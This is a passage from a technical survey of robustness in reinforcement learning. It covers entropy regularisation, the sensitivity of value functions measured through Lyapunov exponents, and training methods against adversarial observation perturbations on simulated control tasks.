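For changed rewards, the entropy penalty equals the worst-case loss exactly. Ashlag and colleagues prove that no such equality is possible for changed dynamics. Let $\Omega(\pi,P)$ be any regulariser that depends only on the policy and the training dynamics and is not always zero. Then no set of alternative dynamics, chosen from the same information, satisfies

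$$\min_{\tilde P}\ \text{return}(\pi,\tilde P)=\text{return}(\pi,P)+\Omega(\pi,P)$$

for every reward function.

The proof uses a constant reward. The return is then the same under all dynamics, so $\Omega(\pi,P)$ must be zero for every policy and every $P$, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem rules out policy entropy, state entropy and any combination of the two, but not lower bounds like those above.

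An exact penalty for changed dynamics must therefore depend on the reward. The earlier bound for process disturbances does, because $L_V$ depends on the reward. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likewise obtains robustness to changed rewards by regularising the policy, but it needs a regulariser on the value function to protect against changed dynamics. In *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Mai and Jaillet (2021) observe that entropy-regularised policies are sensitive to the transition probabilities, and add a separate worst case over them.

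Entropy regularisation can make unlucky episodes worse even when the dynamics are exactly as expected. Ashlag and colleagues measure this with conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst episodes that make up a given fraction of the total. For every positive temperature and every such fraction, they construct a task in which entropy regularisation lowers this average by any chosen amount.

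Suppose a safe action always earns 10, while a risky one earns $-980$ with probability 0.1 and 119.9 otherwise, for an average of 9.91. An ordinary optimal policy always takes the safe action. At $\alpha=1$, the soft-optimal policy takes the risky action about 48 per cent of the time, because the averages are so close. Its average return over the worst 4 per cent of episodes is $-980$, compared with 10 for the ordinary policy. Increasing both the risky action's loss and its gain, while keeping its average the same, widens this gap without changing the policy.

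### Keeping away from failure

The most direct evidence on process disturbances comes from safety work by Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), who study in *Viability of Future Actions* whether a policy avoids failure states, such as a fall, when noise disturbs its actions. They argue that an agent has fewer safe actions near a failure state and so can gain less entropy there. On a grid with four moves, a safe policy's entropy can reach $\ln4\approx1.39$ in most cells, but only $\ln3\approx1.10$ next to a cliff. An entropy-maximising policy therefore tends to stay away from the edge, and a higher temperature pushes it further away.

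The theorems for finite, deterministic systems show that the optimal safe policy collects more total entropy as the temperature rises. They also show that a large enough penalty for failure makes the most likely action safe in every state from which failure is avoidable. They do not show that more entropy means more robustness to action noise, which was tested experimentally instead.

They trained SAC at fixed temperatures without added noise, using 25 runs per temperature. At test time each policy always took its most likely action, and uniform noise disturbed that action at every step. The pendulum's motor accepts commands between $-2$ and 2 and the hopper's motors accept commands between $-1$ and 1, so the largest noise in the table is as strong as the strongest command. The entries are the average percentages of episodes without a failure:

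| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to 1 | Pendulum, noise up to 2 | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 | Hopper, noise up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 42 | 54 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 63 | 92 | 42 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 61 | 83 | 48 |

These gains remain without random actions at deployment, because training changed which states the policy visits. They require a penalty for failure, and Massiani and colleagues show that a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty. Higher temperatures also reduced the return. The pendulum stayed more upright instead of leaning towards its target, and some hoppers learned to stand still. Results for the hopper varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at temperature 1.0 and noise up to 0.5.

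### Pushes, misreadings and disturbances

The reward theorems cover none of the three kinds of state perturbation, since a push or a faulty sensor leaves the reward for each state and action unchanged. The other results cover some of them under restrictive conditions:

| Result | State displacement | Observation perturbation | Process disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and Levine, dynamics bound | Only with suitable random transitions | Not covered | Only with suitable random transitions |
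| Ashlag and colleagues, dynamics bound | Only if the agent still reaches every state it reached in training | Not covered | Only if the agent still reaches every state it reached in training |
| Massiani and colleagues, experiments | Not tested | Not tested | Tested for action noise |

Eysenbach and Levine's dynamics theorem does not cover process disturbances in a deterministic simulator, even though these disturbances change the dynamics. The theorem's divergence contains the ratio $p/\tilde p$, and a deterministic $p$ puts all its probability on one next state. If a push moves that state by a thousandth of a millimetre, $\tilde p$ gives the original state zero probability and the divergence is infinite. A single displacement, which changes the dynamics at one step, also makes the divergence infinite.

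Random transitions help only if the adversary makes them more random. In Eysenbach and Levine's Gaussian example, the divergence is infinite if the adversary keeps the standard deviation at 1, so they let the adversary raise it to $\sqrt2$. A shift of $\beta$ then adds $\beta^2/2$ to the divergence at each step. A real push need not add noise, so even in a noisy system this example does not cover the sloping floor that shifts the robot by the same few millimetres at every step.

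None of the theorems cover observation errors, because they all assume that the policy sees the true state. A misreading could be described as a change in the dynamics, where the intended action produces the outcome of a different action. But in a deterministic simulator the two outcomes usually differ, so the divergence is again infinite. Entropy's only guarantee against misreadings is that the softmax policy is smooth.

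None of the theorems bounds $L_V$ either, and the example of the two buttons that do nothing shows that entropy alone cannot guarantee such a bound.

Eysenbach and Levine claim robustness only to "some disturbances", and they acknowledge that maximum-entropy policies may not withstand more standard sets of disturbances. Their experiments go further than their theorems. In one they displaced the state by moving the puck, and in a button-pressing task they shifted the button's position in the robot's observations. The maximum-entropy policy did better in both tests. The case for SAC's tolerance of pushes and faulty sensors therefore rests on experiments, run at temperatures that an ordinary training run may not use.

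## Measured sensitivity of trained policies

Whether the value function of a trained policy is Lipschitz depends on how fast nearby trajectories separate under that policy. Young and Pugeault measured this rate for three training methods on seven simulated tasks. Two of the methods produced converging trajectories on the simple tasks, but all three produced exponential separation on every walker and cheetah task.

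### Separation rates on seven tasks

Young and Pugeault trained policies with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of deterministic simulations. They used three random seeds for each method and task, and also tested a controller that does nothing. TD3 trains a deterministic policy without an entropy bonus. Dreamer V3 learns a model of the environment and trains its policy, with an entropy bonus, on trajectories that the model predicts. In the three simple tasks, the policy moves a point mass to a target, balances a pole on a cart, or swings the pole up and then balances it. In the other four, a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run, or a cheetah has to run.

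To estimate the maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, Young and Pugeault made one copy of a starting state for each dimension of the state (4 for the cart and pole, 18 for the walker) and displaced each copy by 0.0001. Every 10 steps they recorded how much each displacement had grown, shrank it back to its original size and made the displacements perpendicular again. Otherwise the copies would soon be as far apart as the system allows and stop separating, and the displacements would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth. The average logarithmic growth per step over 1,000 steps gives one exponent per dimension, and the largest is $\lambda$. They averaged the results over 20 starting states.

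The sum of all the exponents is the rate at which the volume of a small cloud of states grows. If $\lambda$ is positive but the sum is negative, the cloud stretches in some direction while its volume shrinks. Young and Pugeault call such a system chaotic.

The exponent $\lambda$ was zero on every task with the idle controller, so the instability came from the policies' actions. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the three simple tasks. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even on these tasks. Its cart and pole kept moving within a region of high reward instead of settling. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three methods were chaotic, although they scored far better than the idle controller.

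SAC is trained with an entropy bonus, so such a bonus does not by itself prevent chaotic dynamics. The experiment does not show whether the bonus made the dynamics more or less stable, because TD3, which has no bonus, also differs from SAC in other ways, and the paper's list of settings does not include SAC's temperature.

### The return curve of a walker

Young and Pugeault also displaced the starting state in Walker Walk by varying amounts in one fixed direction, ran a deterministic SAC policy from each point and plotted the total reward. The curve oscillates rapidly, and almost identical starting states lead to very different totals. The policy does well on average, but a displacement far too small to notice can greatly reduce its return.

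This curve comes closest in the paper to showing $V^\pi$ directly, although it covers only one policy and one direction, and sums 1,000 rewards without discounting. Such a finite sum is still Lipschitz if the dynamics and the reward are, but its constant can be enormous. In an unbounded state space, a displacement that grew by 5 per cent per step would be more than $10^{21}$ times larger after 1,000 steps.

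Young and Pugeault also computed an exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was positive on the walker and cheetah tasks and negative on the simple ones. They report no exception for Dreamer V3, even though its states separated on the simple tasks. The states of two runs can therefore separate while their rewards converge, for instance when a pole wobbles differently in each run but stays upright in both. In such cases the value function may be much smoother than $\lambda$ suggests.

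### A penalty on diverging predictions

To reduce the chaos, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to the policy objective of Dreamer V3. The learned model is random, so repeated predictions from the same starting point differ. They ran it three times over 15 steps and added up the variance of the predicted states $S_t$ and of the model's internal states $H_t$:

$$\mathcal L_\lambda=\sum_{t=1}^{15}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S_t)+\mathrm{Var}(H_t)\big].$$

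A policy that pulls trajectories back together keeps these variances small, but the penalty is only a rough substitute for $\lambda$. Each prediction samples its own actions, so the policy can also lower the penalty by acting less randomly. Slow separation contributes little to the penalty because the horizon is only 15 steps. Over that horizon, a displacement grows about elevenfold at $\lambda=0.16$ but by only 16 per cent at $\lambda=0.01$.

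The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, so the Lipschitz threshold is $-\ln0.99\approx0.01005$. When the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is above this threshold, the guaranteed Hölder exponent is $\beta=0.01005/\lambda$. Young and Pugeault quote this result from Wang and colleagues but do not apply it to their measurements. The following table gives Young and Pugeault's rewards and Lyapunov exponents, with values of $\beta$ calculated from those exponents.

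| Task | Reward, plain | Reward, penalised | $\lambda$, plain | $\lambda$, penalised | $\beta$, plain | $\beta$, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 869.5 | 880.5 | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Cartpole Balance | 978.6 | 970.5 | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781.4 | 866.4 | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Walker Stand | 973.0 | 961.6 | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
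| Walker Walk | 948.6 | 950.7 | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Walker Run | 646.3 | 698.4 | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Cheetah Run | 737.7 | 675.2 | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Only Pointmass fell below the threshold. The exponent for Cartpole Swingup rose, even though its reward improved. Among the walking and running tasks, the exponent improved most in Walker Stand, where the time a displacement takes to double rose from about 4 steps to 11. Halving the bound on the loss from a push there requires a push about 91 times smaller with the penalty, compared with about 114,000 times smaller before, but the value function still has no Lipschitz guarantee.

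These values of $\beta$ are rough estimates. The theorem concerns one starting state and an infinite run, while the measured exponents are averages of 1,000-step estimates over several states and policies. At $\gamma=0.99$ the first 100 steps account for 63 per cent of the total weight, so rapid early separation can affect the value more than the long-run rate does. The paper gives no error ranges for the exponents in this comparison, and with three seeds the smaller differences may be due to chance. $\beta$ is also only a guaranteed minimum, and the negative reward exponents on the cartpole tasks suggest that the value function there may be smoother than the table implies.

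### Tests with noisy observations

Young and Pugeault then added Gaussian noise to every observation, with standard deviations from 0 to 1, and measured the total reward over 240 episodes. None of the policies had been trained with such noise. In four of the six tasks, Dreamer V3 did better with the penalty than without it. In the other two, Walker Stand and Cheetah Run, it did about equally well with or without it.

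Gains in reward under noise did not track reductions in the exponent $\lambda$. Walker Stand had by far the largest reduction of the six tasks but no clear gain in reward, while Cartpole Swingup gained reward even though its exponent rose. One reason may be that the exponent concerns state displacements, while the effect of sensor noise also depends on how steeply the policy's actions change with its input.

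The two are still connected, because a wrong action displaces the next state. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on value estimation, state that above the threshold $Q^\pi$ is Hölder continuous in the action with the same exponent $\beta$. The earlier observation bound assumed a finite $L_{Q,a}$, so $C(L_\pi\varepsilon)^\beta$, for some constant $C$, must replace $L_{Q,a}L_\pi\varepsilon$. At $\beta=0.06$, reducing $L_\pi$ tenfold lowers this bound by only 13 per cent, though the actual loss may fall much more.

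In Walker Stand, the penalty made the trajectories more alike at a noise level of 0.5. More predictable movement does not necessarily earn more reward, because a walker can sway in many ways and still stand.

### Later measurements on walkers and humanoids

In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) measured exponents for SAC and PPO on three walker and three humanoid tasks, again with three seeds. This time they used 100 starting states and computed the growth from the derivatives of the dynamics. They then fine-tuned each policy with a new reward for staying close to the best of 128 recorded runs.

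SAC used a discount factor of 0.99 and PPO used 0.995, so their thresholds differ. For PPO the guarantee requires $\lambda$ below 0.0050.

| Task | SAC (threshold 0.0101) | SAC, fine-tuned | PPO (threshold 0.0050) | PPO, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker Walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| Walker Run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
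| Humanoid Stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

Before fine-tuning, all twelve average Lyapunov exponents were above their thresholds. The guaranteed Hölder exponent for SAC on Humanoid Run was only about 0.05. Fine-tuning brought SAC's average Lyapunov exponent below the threshold on five tasks and close to it on Walker Run. On those five tasks the exponents are still positive, so nearby trajectories separate, but slowly enough for discounting to outweigh the separation.

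PPO fell below its threshold on only two tasks, Humanoid Stand and Humanoid Walk. Young and Pugeault write that fine-tuning cut the exponents of both methods by about a factor of ten, but their figures for PPO show a reduction of at most a factor of 3.2. On Walker Walk, PPO's exponent rose, although the difference is within the error ranges.

A low exponent does not always mean a good controller. PPO's exponents on the humanoid tasks were far below SAC's, although PPO had not learned those tasks at all, with average scores of 83.5, 27.6 and 11.8 out of a possible 1,000. Its exponents could still be low because a robot that has fallen over and stays down can be very stable. Fine-tuning lowered PPO's three scores further, to between 3.7 and 13.3, whereas SAC's humanoid scores rose by 9 per cent on average because the robot fell less often.

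Young and Pugeault attribute the chaos partly to the reward. The usual reward for Humanoid Walk depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso, so it does not directly encourage the policy to keep the arms and legs on a repeatable path. The fine-tuning reward covers every observed dimension, so the large fall in SAC's exponents fits this explanation.

At SAC's long-run average rate of 0.0661 on Walker Walk, a displacement grows about 27-fold in 50 steps. That growth would turn the 0.0005-degree change in torso angle from the 2024 example into only 0.014 degrees, yet the runs in that example were clearly different after about 50 steps. Either the runs separated much faster at first than the long-run average, or the 2024 policy was less stable, which is possible because the two papers used different simulator versions and training settings.

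Young's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos* (2026), presents the variance penalty and the fine-tuning method together. These follow-ups come from the same group as the 2024 result, so they are not independent replications of it.

### Entropy and sensor noise in two chaotic systems

In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) varied the entropy bonus in PPO while keeping the rest of the training method fixed, which none of the experiments above did. They trained ten policies at each of five entropy coefficients, including zero, on the Lorenz system and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, both of which are chaotic without control. The Lorenz system is a simplified three-variable model of convection. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes patterns that vary in space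 and time, such as flame fronts.

The policies trained with exact observations. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues then added Gaussian noise of three different strengths to the observations and measured the relative increase in cost,

$$\frac{J_{\text{noisy}}-J_{\text{exact}}}{J_{\text{exact}}},$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. If noise raises the cost from 10 to 13, this is 0.3. They repeated the test from starting states near several equilibria of each system.

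On the Lorenz system, policies trained with a larger entropy coefficient tended to lose less performance under noise, up to the largest coefficient tested. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, robustness improved up to an intermediate coefficient and then declined. The best coefficient therefore depends on the system.

The bonus coefficient fell steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, and from then on all the policies trained on the same ordinary objective. The lasting difference must come from the policies that early training had produced. The guarantee for softmax policies cannot explain the result, because it applies to a policy that is optimal for an objective that includes the bonus.

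Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues looked for an explanation in the networks' weights. Like Pedley and colleagues, they calculated an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, in this case for the network that computes the mean action. If one layer can stretch a difference by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 4, the two together can stretch it by at most 12. The bounds followed the same pattern as the robustness results. With more entropy, they fell on the Lorenz system, and fell and then rose on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system.

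This fits the observation bound, in which a smaller $L_\pi$ limits the effect of sensor noise. But the product of the norms bounds the policy's Lipschitz constant, not the value function's, so it does not show that early entropy made $V^\pi$ flatter. The policy's true constant may also be far below this product. The experiment changed the norms only by changing the entropy coefficient, so it cannot show that smaller norms caused the robustness.

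A second measure, the Fisher information, has a similar limitation. For a policy with one action, mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ and a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the trace of the Fisher information matrix for the parameters of the mean is

$$\mathbb E_s\big[\|\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\|^2\big]/\sigma^2 .$$

Less robust policies tended to have very large Fisher information in more states. Fisher information uses derivatives with respect to the parameters, however, so it measures how the action changes when the weights change, not when the state changes. It also falls as $\sigma$ grows, so if entropy early in training left a policy with more random actions, its Fisher information would be lower even if its mean action were just as steep.

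### Smooth critics and rough value functions

A trained critic seems to make the steepness of the value function easier to measure, since the critic's slope is simple to compute. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) estimated steepness this way for drones that must reach a target without hitting moving obstacles. They trained the drones with DDPG, an older algorithm related to TD3. They took state-action pairs from recorded flights, put all variables on a common scale, matched each pair with a nearby one, and compared the rewards, next states and critic values.

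For the ordinary policy, the estimated Lipschitz constants were 0.414 for the reward, 1.509 for the transitions and 0.515 for the critic. For a policy trained against an adversary that interfered with its actions, they were 0.505, 1.420 and 6.047. The critic's constant was almost twelve times as large for the second policy, although the reward and transition constants were similar.

Estimates from sampled pairs can miss the steepest places and directions. For the ordinary policy, the 95th percentile of the critic's gradient with respect to the state was 1.097, more than twice the critic's estimated Lipschitz constant. If both figures use the same scale, the estimate is too low, because a Lipschitz constant cannot be smaller than the slope at any point. A transition constant of 1.509 would also make the geometric sum for $L_Q$ diverge at any discount factor above 0.66, yet the critic's estimates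 are small and finite.

A finite Lipschitz constant is expected, because every ordinary critic network has one. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) bounds it by a product of weight norms and activation constants. This product has no term for the environment, so the bound is finite even if the network is untrained or the true value function is discontinuous.

To draw a conclusion about $V^\pi$, one also needs to know the critic's error. If the critic has Lipschitz constant $L_{\text{critic}}$ and is within $e$ of the true value at two states a distance $d$ apart, then

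$$|V^\pi(s)-V^\pi(s')|\le L_{\text{critic}}\,d+2e .$$

In the system with walls, at $\gamma=0.99$, a displacement of 0.0001 from the balance point changes the true value by 63.4. A critic with a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 can change by only 0.1 over that distance, so it must be wrong by at least 31.6 at one of the two states. Its average error over the training data may still be small, because few training states lie that close to the balance point.

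Critics can also be smoother than the true value function because training stopped early, since neural networks learn slow variations before rapid ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. In *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) built a small problem in which the state is a number between 0 and 1, the reward equals the state, and each of two actions moves the state according to a random piecewise linear function. The optimal value function is very jagged, but a network with four layers of 400 units learned a much smoother curve, even when trained directly on the exact values. Using twelve layers did not help, but training the original network for 2,000 passes through the data instead of 400 gave a good fit.

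In a variant with a sine-shaped reward, Yang and colleagues found that rapid variations made up more of the optimal value function as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.99. The gap between a briefly trained critic and the true function is therefore probably widest at the high discount factors common in practice.

In value-estimation experiments by Wang and colleagues, a basic policy gradient method matched or beat PPO on five robot tasks once the critic received 50 or more updates per iteration instead of one. The difference between the actual return and the critic's estimate at the start of an episode then fluctuated around zero. Such a critic is useful for training, but a critic whose errors cancel on average can still miss a large drop in value between two neighbouring states.

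Assuming a moderate Lipschitz constant, which ignores small jumps, can help a learning algorithm explore better. Gottesman and colleagues tested an algorithm that uses an assumed constant to decide where to explore in the swimmer problem, where the true constant is infinite. Large assumed constants made the algorithm explore too much and collect less reward over 50 episodes.

A more direct test of a policy is to run it from both the original and the displaced state and compare the returns. In a deterministic simulator, one long run from each state gives the difference in value almost exactly, without any critic. The Walker Walk curve comes from this kind of test. Such a test can reveal a steep drop in value, but a finite number of runs cannot rule out a drop between the states tested.

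## Training methods that limit sensitivity

Most methods for training robust policies target observation errors. Some limit how much the policy's output changes when the observed state is slightly wrong, and others maximise the return under the worst-case observation errors. None of them directly limits $L_V$, the Lipschitz constant of the value function, so they don't guarantee that perturbing the actual state will cause only a small loss of return.

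### Penalties on changes in the policy

A smoothness penalty adds a second term to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal L(\theta)$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L(\theta)+\kappa\,\mathbb E_s\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s),\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a stochastic policy and the distance between actions for a deterministic one, and $\kappa$ weights the penalty. Zhang and colleagues proposed such a penalty for the SA-MDP, and Bukharin and colleagues used it to train teams of agents. If state perturbations still change a stochastic policy after training, but only slightly in every state, the SA-MDP bound limits the loss of return.

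The maximum inside the penalty is hard to compute, so Bukharin and colleagues approximate it with a few gradient steps that increase $D$. These steps can miss the worst perturbation, so a low penalty does not guarantee that the policy changes little under every allowed perturbation. Convex relaxation instead gives an upper bound on the change in the policy, which may be larger than the true maximum. It starts with the interval of possible values for each input and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each unit's output. Andam and colleagues compute their penalties this way, though only for states that the agent visits in training.

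Penalties based on gradient steps can also make training unstable, because a small change in the policy may greatly change the worst perturbation. Bukharin and colleagues therefore treat the perturbation as a function of the policy's parameters and differentiate through the gradient steps that produced it, so that each update accounts for how the perturbation will change.

In one experiment, four traffic-light controllers were trained on a two-by-two road grid and tested, over five runs per method, with noisy observations, different car speeds, different traffic flows and new road layouts. Rewards stayed more stable with the penalty than without it. Training with random Gaussian noise instead of the penalty helped against Gaussian noise but did poorly when car speeds changed. In a separate test with ten initialisations, the best runs were about equally good for every method, and the penalty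 mainly improved the worst runs. The observation bound does not explain the gains under changed speeds and layouts, because those changes affect the environment itself.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, report results for individual robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained 17 policies per method and reported the median one. On Ant, a four-legged robot, ordinary PPO scored 5,381 without an attack and −3,107 under the worst of six attacks, each able to shift every observed coordinate by up to 0.15. With the SA-MDP penalty, PPO scored almost the same without an attack (5,367) but 2,355 under the worst of the six.

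### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A penalty checks the policy around sampled states, whereas a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant covers every input. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, let $\|W\|_\infty$ be the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. If no input changes by more than $d$, no output changes by more than $\|W\|_\infty d$. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, do not enlarge differences. The whole network therefore satisfies

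$$L_{\text{net}}\le\prod_i\|W_i\|_\infty .$$

The product of the layer norms is usually larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the layers usually don't all receive the differences they stretch most. Suppose a layer turns $(x,y)$ into $(x+y,\,x-y)$, so its norm is 2 when differences are measured by their largest entry. A difference of $(1,1)$ becomes $(2,0)$, and a second identical layer turns this into $(2,2)$, which is no larger. The two layers together have a constant of 2, but the product is 4. In a network with three layers of 64 units built on the same pattern, the product is 64 times the true constant, as long as all units stay active. Units that ReLU switches off can lower the true constant further without changing the product.

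Wu and colleagues use this bound in behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions without using rewards. They rescale each layer so that its norm equals a trainable positive number $b_i$, and add the loss

$$0.001\,\max\Big(\prod_i b_i-L_{\text{target}},\,0\Big).$$

The loss is zero once the product is below the target, so training does not make the policy flatter than the target requires. Because a penalty does not guarantee that the product meets the target, any certificate must use the product reached in training.

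For each task, four copies of an expert were trained with each method from 100 recorded runs. On Humanoid, with a target Lipschitz constant of 5, observation errors of up to 0.03 in each coordinate can change each motor command by at most 0.15, if training meets the target. The ordinary copy scored 5,399 without noise and 2,348 under the worst attack, while the bounded network scored 5,313 and 3,548. A local smoothness penalty gave 5,449 and 2,430. The bounded network's gain was smaller on Hopper, from 889 to 1,094. The target was 5 for Humanoid, 30 for Walker2d and 50 for Hopper. Setting it too high had little effect, and setting it too low reduced the return without noise.

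In a deterministic simulator, a bound on the policy network's Lipschitz constant guarantees a limit on how far a state perturbation can move the action, but it usually doesn't guarantee a limit on how much return the policy can lose. Wu and colleagues bound that loss by assuming that rewards are Lipschitz and that transitions are Lipschitz under total variation, but they don't show that these assumptions hold for their tasks.

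Two factors in their theorems make the certificates looser than necessary. To bound the Euclidean change in an action with $m$ components, they multiply the largest change in any component by $m$, although $\sqrt m$ is enough. For a softmax policy over $m$ actions, they bound the total variation distance by $m^2L_{\text{net}}d/2$. The log-odds argument from the discussion of entropy gives $L_{\text{net}}d/2$, which is smaller by a factor of $m^2$, or 4 for CartPole's two actions.

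Pruning a fixed network cannot worsen Pedley and colleagues' certificate, but during training, later gradient steps can enlarge the remaining weights. In their experiments, which used five seeds per setting, return under attack on Hopper rose with pruning up to about 40 per cent of the weights. On HalfCheetah, return without attack stayed steady up to about 70 per cent. On Walker2d, robustness collapsed beyond 50 per cent.

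The collapse is compatible with the certificate, which bounds only how much an attack can change the return. If pruning leaves a walker unable to walk, an attack on its sensors may reduce its return only slightly further. At the best pruning level for each task and method, performance under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of an unpruned network trained with the SA-MDP penalty.

### Training for the worst-case value

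A smooth policy can still choose a dangerous route. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) gives the example of a valley with a short, narrow bridge and a long, wide one. An agent with clear vision should take the narrow bridge, but in fog the wide one is safer. Training on the return under false observations compares the two routes, which a smoothness penalty does not do.

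One way to do this is to train an adversary by reinforcement learning and alternate between improving it and improving the agent. This roughly doubles the number of environment steps, because the adversary needs its own data. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra data by computing the adversary from the agent's critic. Let $U(s,\hat s)$ be the soft value of acting on the reading $\hat s$ when the true state is $s$. Their adversary chooses each permitted reading with probability proportional to

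$$\exp\big(-U(s,\hat s)/\tau\big).$$

The number $\tau$ is a temperature for the attack. If two readings lead to values of 10 and 0, the adversary picks the worse one 73 per cent of the time at $\tau=10$ and almost always at $\tau=1$. The Bellman equation then uses the value

$$-\tau\ln\mathbb E_{\hat s}\big[\exp(-U(s,\hat s)/\tau)\big],$$

where the expectation is over uniformly random permitted readings. Like log-sum-exp, this expression never amplifies a change in the action values, so discounting makes each Bellman backup a contraction. For a fixed policy, repeated backups therefore converge to a unique value. The proof needs no Lipschitz assumption, but it covers exact backups and not the joint training of neural networks. The limit is also optimistic, since a soft adversary does at most as much damage as the worst one.

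The method has two versions. VALT-SOFT trains a network to imitate the adversary above. VALT-EPS searches for the worst reading, uses it with a fixed probability and otherwise picks a random one. Nakanishi and colleagues compared both with ordinary SAC and with SAC plus the SA-MDP penalty. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest average return under any attack, for the median training run over 20 episodes:

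| Task | SAC | SAC with penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 |
| Hopper | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| Ant | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

On HalfCheetah, every defence lowered the attack-free return by more than 40 per cent. On Walker2d, the simple penalty was the most robust method and barely reduced that return. Both VALT versions also used the penalty on every task except Walker2d, so their advantage on the other tasks comes from combining VALT with the penalty.

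### Acting pessimistically and learning greedily

It is possible to apply worst-case reasoning while learning action values, while choosing actions, or both. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, separated the two. They started from an earlier method in which the agent keeps a set $M$ of true states that are consistent with its observations and past actions. It then takes the action

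$$\arg\max_a\min_{m\in M}Q(m,a),$$

and uses the same worst case in the Bellman target from which it learns $Q$. The new method, PB-GT, collects data under attack with this cautious rule but learns from the ordinary target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. After training, it takes the greedy action for whatever it observes.

The main test used a 5-by-5 grid with a reward of 10 at one cell, a penalty of 10 at another and a cost of 1 per step. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell as the agent's position. Each action-value function ran with both ways of choosing actions, over 500 training runs. The last column averages each run's lowest return over 21 learned attackers and no attack:

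| Action values learned by | Action rule when tested | Return without attack | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | greedy | 7.4 | −969 |
| PB-GT | greedy | 7.5 | −950 |
| PB-GT | worst case | −732 | −848 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | worst case | −687 | −744 |

As proposed, PB-GT was barely more robust than ordinary Q-learning. Most of the protection came from choosing actions cautiously at test time. That rule hurt performance when there was no attacker, because the agent could rarely narrow $M$ down to one cell, and about 70 per cent of episodes ran to the limit of 1,000 steps.

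On CartPole, where the maximum return is 500, PB-GT scored 134 under a random-search attack over five runs, compared with 300 for ordinary Q-learning. Pessimistic Q-learning reached 459. Keeping the ordinary network and changing only the action rule gave 500, with no loss when there was no attack. However, the rule took about 34 times as much computation per action, and Venkatesh and colleagues used the true dynamics to track the possible states.

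PB-GT fails because its ordinary target leads to the optimal values of the problem without an attacker when $\gamma<1$ and the data cover every state and action. Attacks during training change which states the agent visits, but they do not change these values. The pessimistic target, however, may have no solution, because its backup is not a contraction in general.

If $Q^*$ has Lipschitz constant $L_Q$ in the state and every candidate in $M$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the observation, the cautious and greedy actions are each at most $2L_Q\varepsilon$ worse than the best action. The cautious rule can therefore have a large advantage over the greedy rule only where this bound is large, as it is next to the penalty cell.

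### Why adversarial training can lose return

If no permitted misreading changes the best action, the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal under attack, so robustness should cost nothing. Li and colleagues nevertheless found a large cost when they trained PPO directly against the most damaging adversary. Their comparison also includes the SA-MDP penalty and their own method, BARPO. Each cell again gives the return without an attack and under the worst attack:

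| Task | Ordinary PPO | Worst-case training | Penalty | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
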